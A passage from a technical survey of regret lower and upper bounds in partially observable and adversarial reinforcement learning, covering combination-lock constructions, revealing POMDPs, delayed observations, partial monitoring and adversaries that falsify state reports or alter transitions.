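Without further assumptions, the number of episodes needed to learn a POMDP can grow exponentially with H. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove this with an environment that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent is in a good state or a bad one, and both produce the same observation. One action keeps it in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε if every action was right and with probability ½ otherwise.

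The agent learns nothing until the final reward, which depends only on whether the whole sequence of actions was right. The problem is therefore a bandit with Aᴴ arms, one for each sequence, and finding the right one takes on the order of Aᴴ/ε² episodes.

With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million sequences. If ε = 0.1, the inequality in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' proof implies that any algorithm has at most a 10% chance of having identified the right sequence after a million episodes, averaged over the possible locks. Its chance is no better in any earlier episode, so its average regret is at least 90,000, compared with 100,000 for an agent that never finds the sequence. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) also uses a lock of this type to prove a lower bound on cumulative regret.

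If the agent could see its state, it would find out immediately whether an action was wrong. It could learn the first nine actions one at a time, in at most 36 episodes, and would then only need to find the best of four final actions.

Hiding the state doesn't lower the value of the best policy here, because an agent that knows the sequence can enter it without seeing the state. The clean and same-view benchmarks are therefore equal, and all the regret comes from learning. On the belt where the adversary reports every item as red, the agent has little to learn, but the missing information lowers the value of every policy.

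Seeing most of the state may not help. In *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) study states with several components, such as the conditions of different wireless channels, when the agent can inspect only some of them at each step. They prove that some environments require on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² episodes even if the agent can inspect all but one component. To see why, suppose the state contains ten random bits, and the agent is on the right path if the number of ones is even. Any nine of the bits look like independent coin tosses, so they don't reveal whether the agent is on the right path. If the environment draws new bits at every step, inspecting different ones over time doesn't help either.

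Shi and colleagues also find two cases where regret of order √T is possible. In one, the agent receives a noisy signal about the components it didn't inspect. In the other, the components change independently and the agent's choice of what to inspect is restricted.

### How much do the observations reveal?

Most positive results for POMDPs exclude such locks by requiring the observations to reveal something about the state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) requires any two mixtures that share no hidden state to produce different distributions of observations. This is stronger than requiring each pair of states to look different. For example, if three states produce the report "red" with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, an equal mixture of the first and third looks exactly like the second.

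The revealing constant α measures how well the observations meet this requirement. The observation probabilities form a matrix with one column per hidden state. An agent that knows this matrix can use an inverse of it to work out how often each state occurs from how often it sees each observation. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP as α-revealing if some such inverse magnifies errors by a factor of at most 1/α.

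For a sensor with two states that errs with probability q, the matrix and its inverse are

M = [1 − q, q; q, 1 − q] and M⁻¹ = [1 − q, −q; −q, 1 − q]/(1 − 2q),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The absolute values in each column of the inverse add up to 1/(1 − 2q), so

α = 1 − 2q.

At q = 0.45, α is 0.1, so if the agent's estimate of how often the sensor reports "red" is off by one percentage point, its estimate of how often the state really is red is off by ten points.

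This calculation assumes that the next state depends on earlier states or actions. If every item's colour is an independent coin toss, the definition gives α = 1 for any q, because the agent never needs to distinguish one mixture of states from another. A poor sensor then lowers the value of the best policy but doesn't make that policy harder to learn.

Several observations together can sometimes reveal the state when one isn't enough. The m-step revealing condition applies the same test to the probabilities of the next m observations, given the m − 1 actions between them. Only some action sequences have to reveal the state, and the agent may have to give up reward to take them.

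### √T or T^(2/3)?

Chen and colleagues show that it matters a great deal whether the agent has to act in a particular way to find out its state. Their bounds, ignoring factors of H and logarithms, are:

| What reveals the state | Lower bound on regret | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each single observation | √(S·√O·A·T)/α | S·O·√(A·T)/α |
| Only m ≥ 2 steps together | (S·√O·Aᵐ/α²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | (S²·O·Aᵐ/α²)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |

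The total reward per episode is at most 1, and the upper bounds assume that O is at least of order SA. The lower bounds also require long episodes and a small α (at most 1/(5H) for single observations and 0.1 for several steps). These lower bounds can't exceed T or, up to factors of H, √(S·A^(H/2)·T), because an agent can always ignore the observations and try whole sequences of actions.

If the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, the average loss per episode can fall tenfold when regret is of order √T, but only by a factor of 4.6 when it is of order T^(2/3).

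The hard environment used to prove the T^(2/3) bound begins with a tree whose states the agent can see. Only one action, taken at one particular leaf and step, can lead to the good state of a combination lock, and it does so with probability ε. Every other choice leads to the bad state. The agent can't see which of these two states it is in, and it needs the right password to stay in the good state and earn a high reward.

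At each step inside the lock, the agent can take a "revealing" action. This gives one observation with a little information about the state, then ends the episode without a reward. The revealing action is never part of the password, so the agent can't check its state and earn the high reward in the same episode.

A simplified calculation gives the exponent. Suppose the agent needs X/ε² checks to find an improvement worth ε per episode, and loses a reward of 1 on each check. It then loses X/ε² in total by checking, or εT if it never finds the improvement. The two losses are equal when ε = (X/T)^(1/3), and each is then X^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Setting X = S·√O·Aᵐ/α² gives the lower bound in the table.

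With X = 100 and T = 100 million, the regret is about a million. If the agent could check without giving up reward, each episode spent learning would lose only ε. The total regret would then be X/ε if the agent learned and εT if it didn't. These are equal when both are √(XT), which is 100,000 here. When every observation reveals something about the state, the agent can learn while still collecting reward, so regret of order √T is possible.

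The factor √O in X arises because the observation after a check is hard to interpret. In the bad state, all the symbols are equally likely. In the good state, some are slightly more common than others, but the agent doesn't know which. No single symbol is evidence for either state, so the agent has to look for symbols that repeat more often than they would in the bad state. This takes on the order of √O/σ² checks, where O is the number of symbols and σ is the size of the imbalance. With 10,000 symbols instead of 100, the agent needs ten times as many checks.

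The bounds in the table establish how regret depends on T and α, but not how it depends on S and O. For single observations, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of √(S·O^1.5), which is about 100 with ten states and 100 observations. Chen and colleagues found an algorithm for their own hard environments whose regret is lower than the general upper bound. To close the gap completely, researchers will need harder environments, better general algorithms or both.

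These results concern how much data an agent needs, not how much computation. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps every model that fits the data well and follows the best policy for the one with the highest achievable expected reward. Planning in a POMDP is computationally hard in general, even when the agent knows the model.

### Results since 2023

*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) improves on the T^(2/3) rate of Xiong and colleagues against a benchmark with full memory. The agent must know the observation probabilities in advance, and the observations must be revealing. These conditions would suit a sensor whose error rate the manufacturer has measured, but not an unknown attack.

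*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure their state. If rewards depend only on the part of the state that the agent always sees, the option to measure makes the POMDP two-step revealing with α = 1. The number of samples needed to find a good policy then grows only polynomially with H. This doesn't guarantee low regret, because measurements in this model can do harm later. The same conflict between gaining information and earning reward produces the T^(2/3) bound, although Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover an α this large.

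The number of possible observations matters much less if each one can come from only one hidden state, as when a robot's camera images always show which room it is in. The agent then only has to learn which images belong to which room. For this case, *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √(AHT) + n for n possible observations, under conditions on the numbers of states, actions and observations. Because n is added to the √T term, it matters less as T grows, whereas O multiplies the √T term in Chen and colleagues' bound for noisy observations. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that when the agent can learn to identify the hidden state from its observations, partial observability makes learning harder but does not fundamentally change how much data the agent needs.

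### From faulty sensors to adversaries

A sensor that errs with a fixed probability in each state turns an MDP into a POMDP. If q is the error probability of a sensor with two states, the upper bound for single observations grows like √T/(1 − 2q), with the same factor 1/(1 − 2q) as in the flipped-reward example. But a learner with a faulty state sensor usually can't approach the clean benchmark, whereas the learner in that example could.

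An adaptive adversary doesn't have a fixed error probability. Take the version of the conveyor belt where a shift of ten items earns 1 only if every push is right, and suppose one report in ten is false:

| How the false reports arise | Chance of a perfect shift if the arm trusts every report | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each report is false with probability 0.1 | 35% | 35% |
| Exactly one report per shift is false, at a random position | 0 | 10% |

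In the second row, the arm's best response is to pick one report at random and do the opposite of what it suggests. The adversary falsifies the same share of reports in both cases but does much more damage when it coordinates the false reports.

This coordinated adversary follows a fixed rule, so a larger POMDP could still describe it if the hidden state also recorded whether the adversary has already falsified a report in this shift. This quickly becomes impractical as the adversary's memory grows. An adversary that remembers the last ten true colours can multiply the number of hidden states by 1,024, and the upper bound for single observations grows at least in proportion. If the adversary also changes its strategy from one episode to the next, there is no fixed set of observation probabilities to learn.

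POMDP lower bounds carry over to adaptive adversaries because an adversary can always imitate a faulty sensor. POMDP upper bounds generally don't, because an algorithm designed for fixed observation probabilities has no guarantee when an adversary changes them. Liu, Deng and colleagues' result for adversaries that choose a new strategy each episode shows that this isn't only a weakness of current algorithms. Guarantees that hold against every adaptive adversary do apply to POMDPs, since such an adversary could be imitating a faulty sensor.

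Transferring a lower bound from a POMDP to an adversary requires three checks:

- The adversary's limits must allow the false reports. A sensor that errs with probability q falsifies about qHT reports, so an adversary that can falsify only C of them can imitate it for about C/(qH) episodes. At q = 0.1, H = 10 and C = 1,000, that is 1,000 episodes.
- The rewards must not give the state away, as they did in Lu and colleagues' relabelling experiment. Liu and colleagues let rewards depend only on observations for this reason.
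- The benchmark must be at least as high as the one in the POMDP bound. The clean benchmark always is. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which evaluates each policy against its own worst adversary, can be lower.

The combination lock passes all three checks if the adversary can report the bad state as the good one at every step. The final reward shows only whether the whole sequence of actions was right. The right sequence earns the same reward whatever the adversary reports, so all the benchmarks are equal. An adversary that can make just two states indistinguishable at each step can therefore make learning take exponentially many episodes.

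*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies an opponent that responds to the agent's policy. It measures policy regret, which compares the agent with a fixed policy and accounts for how the opponent would have responded to that policy. The lower bound is of order √(d_E·T), where d_E measures the complexity of the class of possible models. But the proof uses an opponent that does nothing and observations that fully reveal the state, which makes the problem an ordinary bandit. The bound therefore doesn't show how much regret an adaptive opponent or a hidden state can add.

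### Reports that are late but true

Delayed state reports raise regret much less than reports that never reveal the state. In the model of Lee and Jamieson (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning*, the agent sees each state up to D steps late and has to choose its actions in the meantime. They prove that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order

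H√(DSAT),

up to logarithmic factors. The transition kernel is the same at every step, and the comparison is with the best policy that has the same delay. The result improves the earlier upper bound by Chen, Meng and colleagues by a factor of √H·D².

With 100 states, 10 actions, 40 steps and a delay of nine steps, the agent's decision can depend on the last state it saw and the nine actions it has taken since, which gives 100 billion combinations. However, the agent has to learn only 1,000 transition distributions, one for each state-action pair, and it eventually sees the result of every action. The delay therefore only triples the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

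The factor √D arises because the agent's estimates must be accurate enough for every queue of actions at once. There are Aᴰ possible queues, but the data needed grows with the logarithm of that number, D log A. If each action can lead to at most B next states and B is smaller than D, it is enough for the estimates to be accurate for every assignment of values to those B states. B then replaces D in the upper bound, so longer delays eventually stop making the problem harder to learn.

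Lee and Jamieson prove the lower bound using a problem about d coins with unknown biases, some towards heads and some towards tails. Each toss uses a randomly chosen coin. Estimating the average bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, but estimating the average size of the biases, regardless of direction, takes at least on the order of d/(ε² log d) tosses. The lower bound holds when the episodes are long enough and there are enough states and possible next states relative to the delay.

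If the combination lock showed the agent all its states after each episode, the agent would still have to enter the whole sequence blindly, but it would then see exactly where it went wrong. It could find the password one action at a time, in a number of episodes that grows like AH instead of Aᴴ. For learning, then, getting true information at all matters more than getting it in time to act on it.

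A delay can still greatly lower the value of the best available policy, and this regret doesn't include that loss. The delay also makes planning harder. Lee and Jamieson cite a proof that approximating the best value is NP-hard when the agent sees no states during an episode, even if it knows the transition kernel. Their own algorithm takes time exponential in D.

### When feedback allows only linear regret

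Partial monitoring is a simpler model without states, in which the learner may never see its own losses. As *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2024) describes it, an adversary picks an outcome in each round and the learner picks an action without seeing the outcome. One known table gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the symbol the learner sees. Regret compares the learner with the best single action.

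A classification theorem divides these games into four classes according to how fast the lowest possible regret grows with T. Versions of the conveyor belt illustrate all four. Here the arm must choose before it sees the item's colour, and a wrong push loses 1:

| What the arm can do and see | Class | Order of regret | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours belong on the left | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
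| Push left or right and see whether it was right | Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Push without feedback, or inspect an item, which shows its colour but also loses 1 | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Push without feedback, with no way to inspect | Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The last column ignores constants.

The class depends on which actions provide the information needed to compare losses. Two actions are neighbours if, for some outcome frequencies, they tie for best and a small change in those frequencies can make either one the only best action. A game is easy if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours from the symbols it sees when it takes those two actions. It is hard if some comparison requires a different action, such as inspecting. The learner then has to give up reward to get information, which leads to T^(2/3) regret, as in the POMDP with a revealing action.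 If no combination of actions provides the information for some comparison, regret is linear.

*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports that the same four classes extend to games with infinitely many outcomes when losses and observations depend linearly on features of the actions. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) considers learners that see a context before acting. In its example, a service can answer a request with a weak model or query a strong one, and it finds out whether the weak model's answer was correct only if it queries the strong model. If these are the only two options and a query has a fixed cost, the game is easy without contexts, because the query is one of the two actions being compared.

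False reward reports also fit this model. If the outcome specifies both which push is right and whether the adversary reverses the report, the game is hopeless. This agrees with Everitt and colleagues' result for unrestricted false rewards.

The classification can't express a limit on how often the adversary lies, so the analysis has to include that limit separately. If the adversary reverses each report with a known probability of 10%, regret of order √T is possible, even though the tables contain the same outcomes as in the hopeless game. Tsuchiya and colleagues study random outcomes that an adversary can change by a total amount C. If their algorithm's regret bound without corruption is R, corruption adds at most order √(CR) in easy games and (C²R)^(1/3) in hard ones. With R = 100 and C = 1,000, these terms are about 320 and 460. Changing an outcome changes the real loss as well as the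 feedback, so these bounds don't cover an adversary that falsifies only the feedback.

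## Does it matter whether the adversary changes the environment or only the agent's view of it?

An adversary can confuse an agent by misreporting its state, or by moving it to another state and reporting that state truthfully. Suppose every item on the conveyor belt is red. One adversary replaces each item with a blue one, and another reports the red items as blue. The arm sees blue items in both cases. If it follows the correct rule for blue items and pushes every item right, it earns 10 per shift against the first adversary and 0 against the second.

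The two-world argument shows that an arm loses at least 5 per shift against one of the adversaries if it can't see its rewards and doesn't know which adversary it faces. If it does see its rewards, it can identify the adversary after a single push.

Replacing the items does no harm here, because a blue item is worth as much as a red one. But in a maze, an adversary that keeps carrying a robot back to the entrance stops every policy from earning any reward. False reports can't stop every policy. If the robot's moves have fixed results, a memorised route leads to the exit whatever the adversary reports.

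The two adversaries also hide different information. An agent that sees its true state may not know what its next action will do, whereas an agent that receives false reports may not know which state it is in, even if it knows what every action does in every state. In a one-step episode, nothing follows the action, so only uncertainty about the current state matters. An agent that sees its true state then has regret of order √(SAT), as in an ordinary contextual bandit, even if an adversary picks the state. If reports can be false, two states that the agent cannot tell apart are enough to force regret of T/2 against the clean benchmark.

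### A lock with visible states

In longer episodes, changing the transitions can do much more damage. Suppose the adversary picks a new transition kernel before every episode. The agent sees its true states and rewards but never the kernel, which is called bandit feedback. The benchmark is the single policy that would have earned the most over the same T kernels.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the regret is then at least of order min(√(2ᴴT), T), even with two states and two actions at each step. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a simpler version of the hard case, structured like a building with H floors.

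Each floor has a red room and a blue room, one of which is "good". The robot starts in a good room. As in the combination lock for POMDPs, each floor has one action that leads to the next good room, and that action is the same in every episode. After any mistake, the robot can reach only bad rooms. The final reward follows the same rule as in the lock.

In each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for every floor to decide which colour is good. The robot sees the true colour of its room, but above the first floor that colour is equally likely to be red or blue whether or not the robot is still on the right path. The coin toss works like a one-time encryption key, so the colours contain no information about the robot's progress.

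As in the combination lock, the robot therefore faces a bandit problem with Aᴴ arms. Its regret is linear in T until T exceeds Aᴴ, and at least of order √(AᴴT) after that. With S/2 separate pairs of rooms, each used in its own share of the episodes, the bound rises to order √(AᴴST).

Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the robot could do far better, with regret of order √(H³S²AT log A), if it saw each episode's kernel afterwards. The exponential growth in H therefore comes from hiding the kernel rather than from changing it.

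### Moving the agent can imitate hiding its state

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, show that an adversary that moves the agent can reproduce any POMDP in an environment where every state is visible. They turn each step of the POMDP into two:

1. The agent acts, and its new state records its last observation and this action.
2. The adversary moves the agent to a state that stands for the next observation. It picks this state with the probability that the POMDP would give to that observation after everything that has happened in the episode.

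For a POMDP with A actions and O observations, this takes OA + O states. The agent has the same experiences as in the POMDP, with rewards included in the observations, so lower bounds for POMDPs also apply to adversaries that move the agent. Liu, Wang and Jin use a combination lock to prove that regret is at least of order min(T, 2ᴴ) in an environment whose size doesn't grow with H. The bound holds even if the agent sees every move the adversary makes and the adversary follows the same rule in every episode.

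The construction preserves the same-view benchmark but not the clean benchmark, because the POMDP's hidden state doesn't exist in the new environment, so no policy there can use it.

### Why regret can still be sublinear in T

Schlisselberg and colleagues match the lower bound of √(AᴴST), up to logarithms and factors of H, with an algorithm that doesn't learn the transitions. It keeps a weight for every deterministic memoryless policy and picks one at random each episode according to the weights. After the episode, it updates its estimate for every policy that would have taken the same actions in the states visited. The number of policies is huge but finite and doesn't grow with T, and one of them is the benchmark, so the average loss per episode relative to the benchmark approaches zero.

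With two confusable states and the clean benchmark, no policy available to the agent achieves the benchmark value. The agent loses ½ per round even if it tries them all.

Sublinear regret may be of little practical use here. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, √(AᴴST) falls below T only after a trillion episodes, ignoring constants and factors of H. The algorithm must also store a weight for each of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A faster method is unlikely to exist in general. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret of poly(S, A, H) · Tᵅ with α < 1 unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This holds even if the agent knows the environment and learns the adversary's policy after each episode.

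### Competing with policies that remember

In an ordinary MDP, a memoryless policy can be optimal. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that this fails when the transition kernel changes between episodes. Suppose a robot passes through a red or a blue room, then enters a hall with two exits. In half of the episodes, the adversary sends the robot through the red room and puts the prize behind the left exit. In the other half, it sends the robot through the blue room and puts the prize behind the right exit. A robot that remembers the colour always finds the prize, while a memoryless one finds it half the time.

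*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general explanation, which the same example illustrates. An adversary that picks an environment at random in each round presents the agent with a mixture of environments. A mixture of bandit problems is another bandit problem, so adversarial rewards don't make bandits much harder, but a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP. In the hall, the chance that "left" leads to the prize is 1 or 0 depending on the earlier room, so no table based only on the current state describes it. The paper proves that the difficulty of learning against an adversary depends on the full set of such mixtures. For MDPs, its measure of difficulty is exponentially larger for this set than for the MDPs alone.

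Against the best policy with memory, Wang, Ji and colleagues prove that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order

√((SA)ᴴ · T).

With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this falls below T only after 10³⁰ episodes, compared with 10¹² for the memoryless benchmark.

Some of this extra regret arises because the comparison policy is chosen in hindsight, so it can fit random events that no agent could have predicted. Liu, Wang and Jin describe a game with one state and two actions, in which the agent earns 1 if its last action matches the adversary's. The adversary chooses all its actions by coin toss, so every agent is right half the time on average. If each episode has 20 steps, the adversary's first 19 actions form one of 524,288 patterns, and few patterns occur twice in 10,000 episodes. A policy chosen afterwards can match each pattern to the action that followed it, and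 would earn about 9,950. The agent earns about 5,000, so its regret is almost 5,000.

### Should the policy be judged in the changed environment?

The benchmark so far faces the same changed transitions as the agent. Work on corruption budgets usually judges policies in the original environment instead. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, compare the two choices. They write Cᴾ for the total change to the transitions: at every step of every episode, they take the state-action pair whose next-state probabilities changed most, and add up the absolute changes. Cᴸ is the total change to the losses, or equivalently the rewards. As functions of T and the corruption, the achievable rates are:

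| Where the policies are judged | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| The changed environment | √T + Cᴾ |
| The original environment | √T + Cᴾ + Cᴸ |

The reward term disappears from the first row because the agent and the benchmark both earn the changed rewards. Suppose pushing left earns 1 and pushing right earns 0, but the adversary swaps the actual rewards for the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. "Always left" then earns 9,000, and a good learner falls short of that by about √T = 100 at most. Under the original rewards, "always left" earns 10,000, but a learner that adapted to the swap earns almost nothing in the first 1,000 rounds, so its regret is about 1,000, the size of Cᴸ.

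The transition term remains in both rows. Jin and colleagues' algorithm estimates a single kernel from all the episodes, and changed transitions distort this estimate. Their bound multiplies Cᴾ by HS⁴A, which is 10 billion with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. The theorem therefore shows that the damage grows in proportion to Cᴾ, but it gives little information about how large the damage would be in an environment of this size.

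### When only a few steps are vulnerable

A budget poorly describes an attack that always targets the same point, such as one insecure router in a network. If the adversary controls a single transition in every episode, Cᴾ can be of order T, and the bounds above become linear in T.

Schlisselberg and colleagues instead count the vulnerable steps. The adversary may choose the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode as it likes, while the others follow an unknown but stable kernel. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the benchmark is memoryless, their algorithm has regret of order

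H√(S³ · A^(Λ+1) · T),

ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less for large T. The exponent now depends on Λ instead of H. With 100 states, 10 actions and one vulnerable step, the square root falls below T after 100 million episodes, and each further vulnerable step multiplies this number by 10. The power of A can't be lower, because the adversary can build the lock from the vulnerable steps alone.

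The method separates what the adversary controls from what it doesn't. Suppose the agent had a record of where it was, what it did and where it went next at each vulnerable step. Given that record, the probability of reaching any later state depends only on the agent's policy and the stable steps, so it is the same in every episode and the agent can learn it. The probability of the recorded transitions does change between episodes. The algorithm treats it as part of the loss, because existing algorithms for adversarial losses can handle arbitrary changes. The number of possible records grows exponentially with Λ, which is why Λ appears in the exponent.

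The algorithm requires the agent to know which steps are vulnerable. An agent that doesn't know can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of vulnerable steps, or 45 copies if two of ten steps are vulnerable. This raises the regret to order T^(2/3), a rate that Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt is optimal.

### Do these bounds apply to false state reports?

The lower bound of √(AᴴT) still holds when the adversary changes only the agent's view, because false reports can hide the robot's progress just as they can in the combination lock. The adversary can keep the red room as the good one on every floor and randomly swap the two colours in its reports.

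Upper bounds carry over only if the algorithm doesn't rely on a transition kernel, because false reports generally don't follow one. Suppose all the items in a shift have the same colour and the adversary falsifies each report with probability 0.1. The next report is "red" with probability close to 0.9 after nine reports of "red" and one of "blue", but with probability close to 0.1 after ten reports of "blue". The latest report is "blue" in both cases, so no kernel for the reports can give both probabilities. Jin and colleagues' theorem and the result on vulnerable steps both assume that each episode has a kernel.

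The method for vulnerable steps could probably be adapted. A single false report affects two observed transitions, the one into the reported state and the one out of it. If the agent treats both as vulnerable, its record covers the true states before and after the false report.

The algorithm that puts a weight on every policy needs less adaptation because it only compares the rewards of whole policies. The agent can run it on policies that base each action on all the reports so far. Such a policy assigns an action to each of about Sᴴ possible series of reports. If the adversary fixes its strategies in advance, the same calculation gives regret of order √((SA)ᴴT) against the best such policy, ignoring logarithms and factors of H. This bound is sublinear in T, but regret against the clean benchmark can still be linear.

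The two adversaries differ most under a weaker benchmark, the reward the best policy could guarantee against the most harmful adversary. For an adversary that moves the agent, Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark is of order H²(SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for large T, with no exponential dependence on H. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) reports a √T rate for games in which the agent can't see its opponent's actions.

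No such guarantee is possible for false reports. In the building, an adversary that controls the transitions can send the robot to a bad room whatever the robot does, so the robot can't guarantee more than it would earn by acting at random. An adversary that only misreports the colours can't stop the correct sequence from working, so the guaranteed value stays as high as it would be without the adversary. But the robot still has to search Aᴴ sequences to reach that value. With 20 floors, two rooms per floor and four actions, Tian and colleagues' bound falls below T after about 500 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under false reports, the robot has about a trillion sequences to search.
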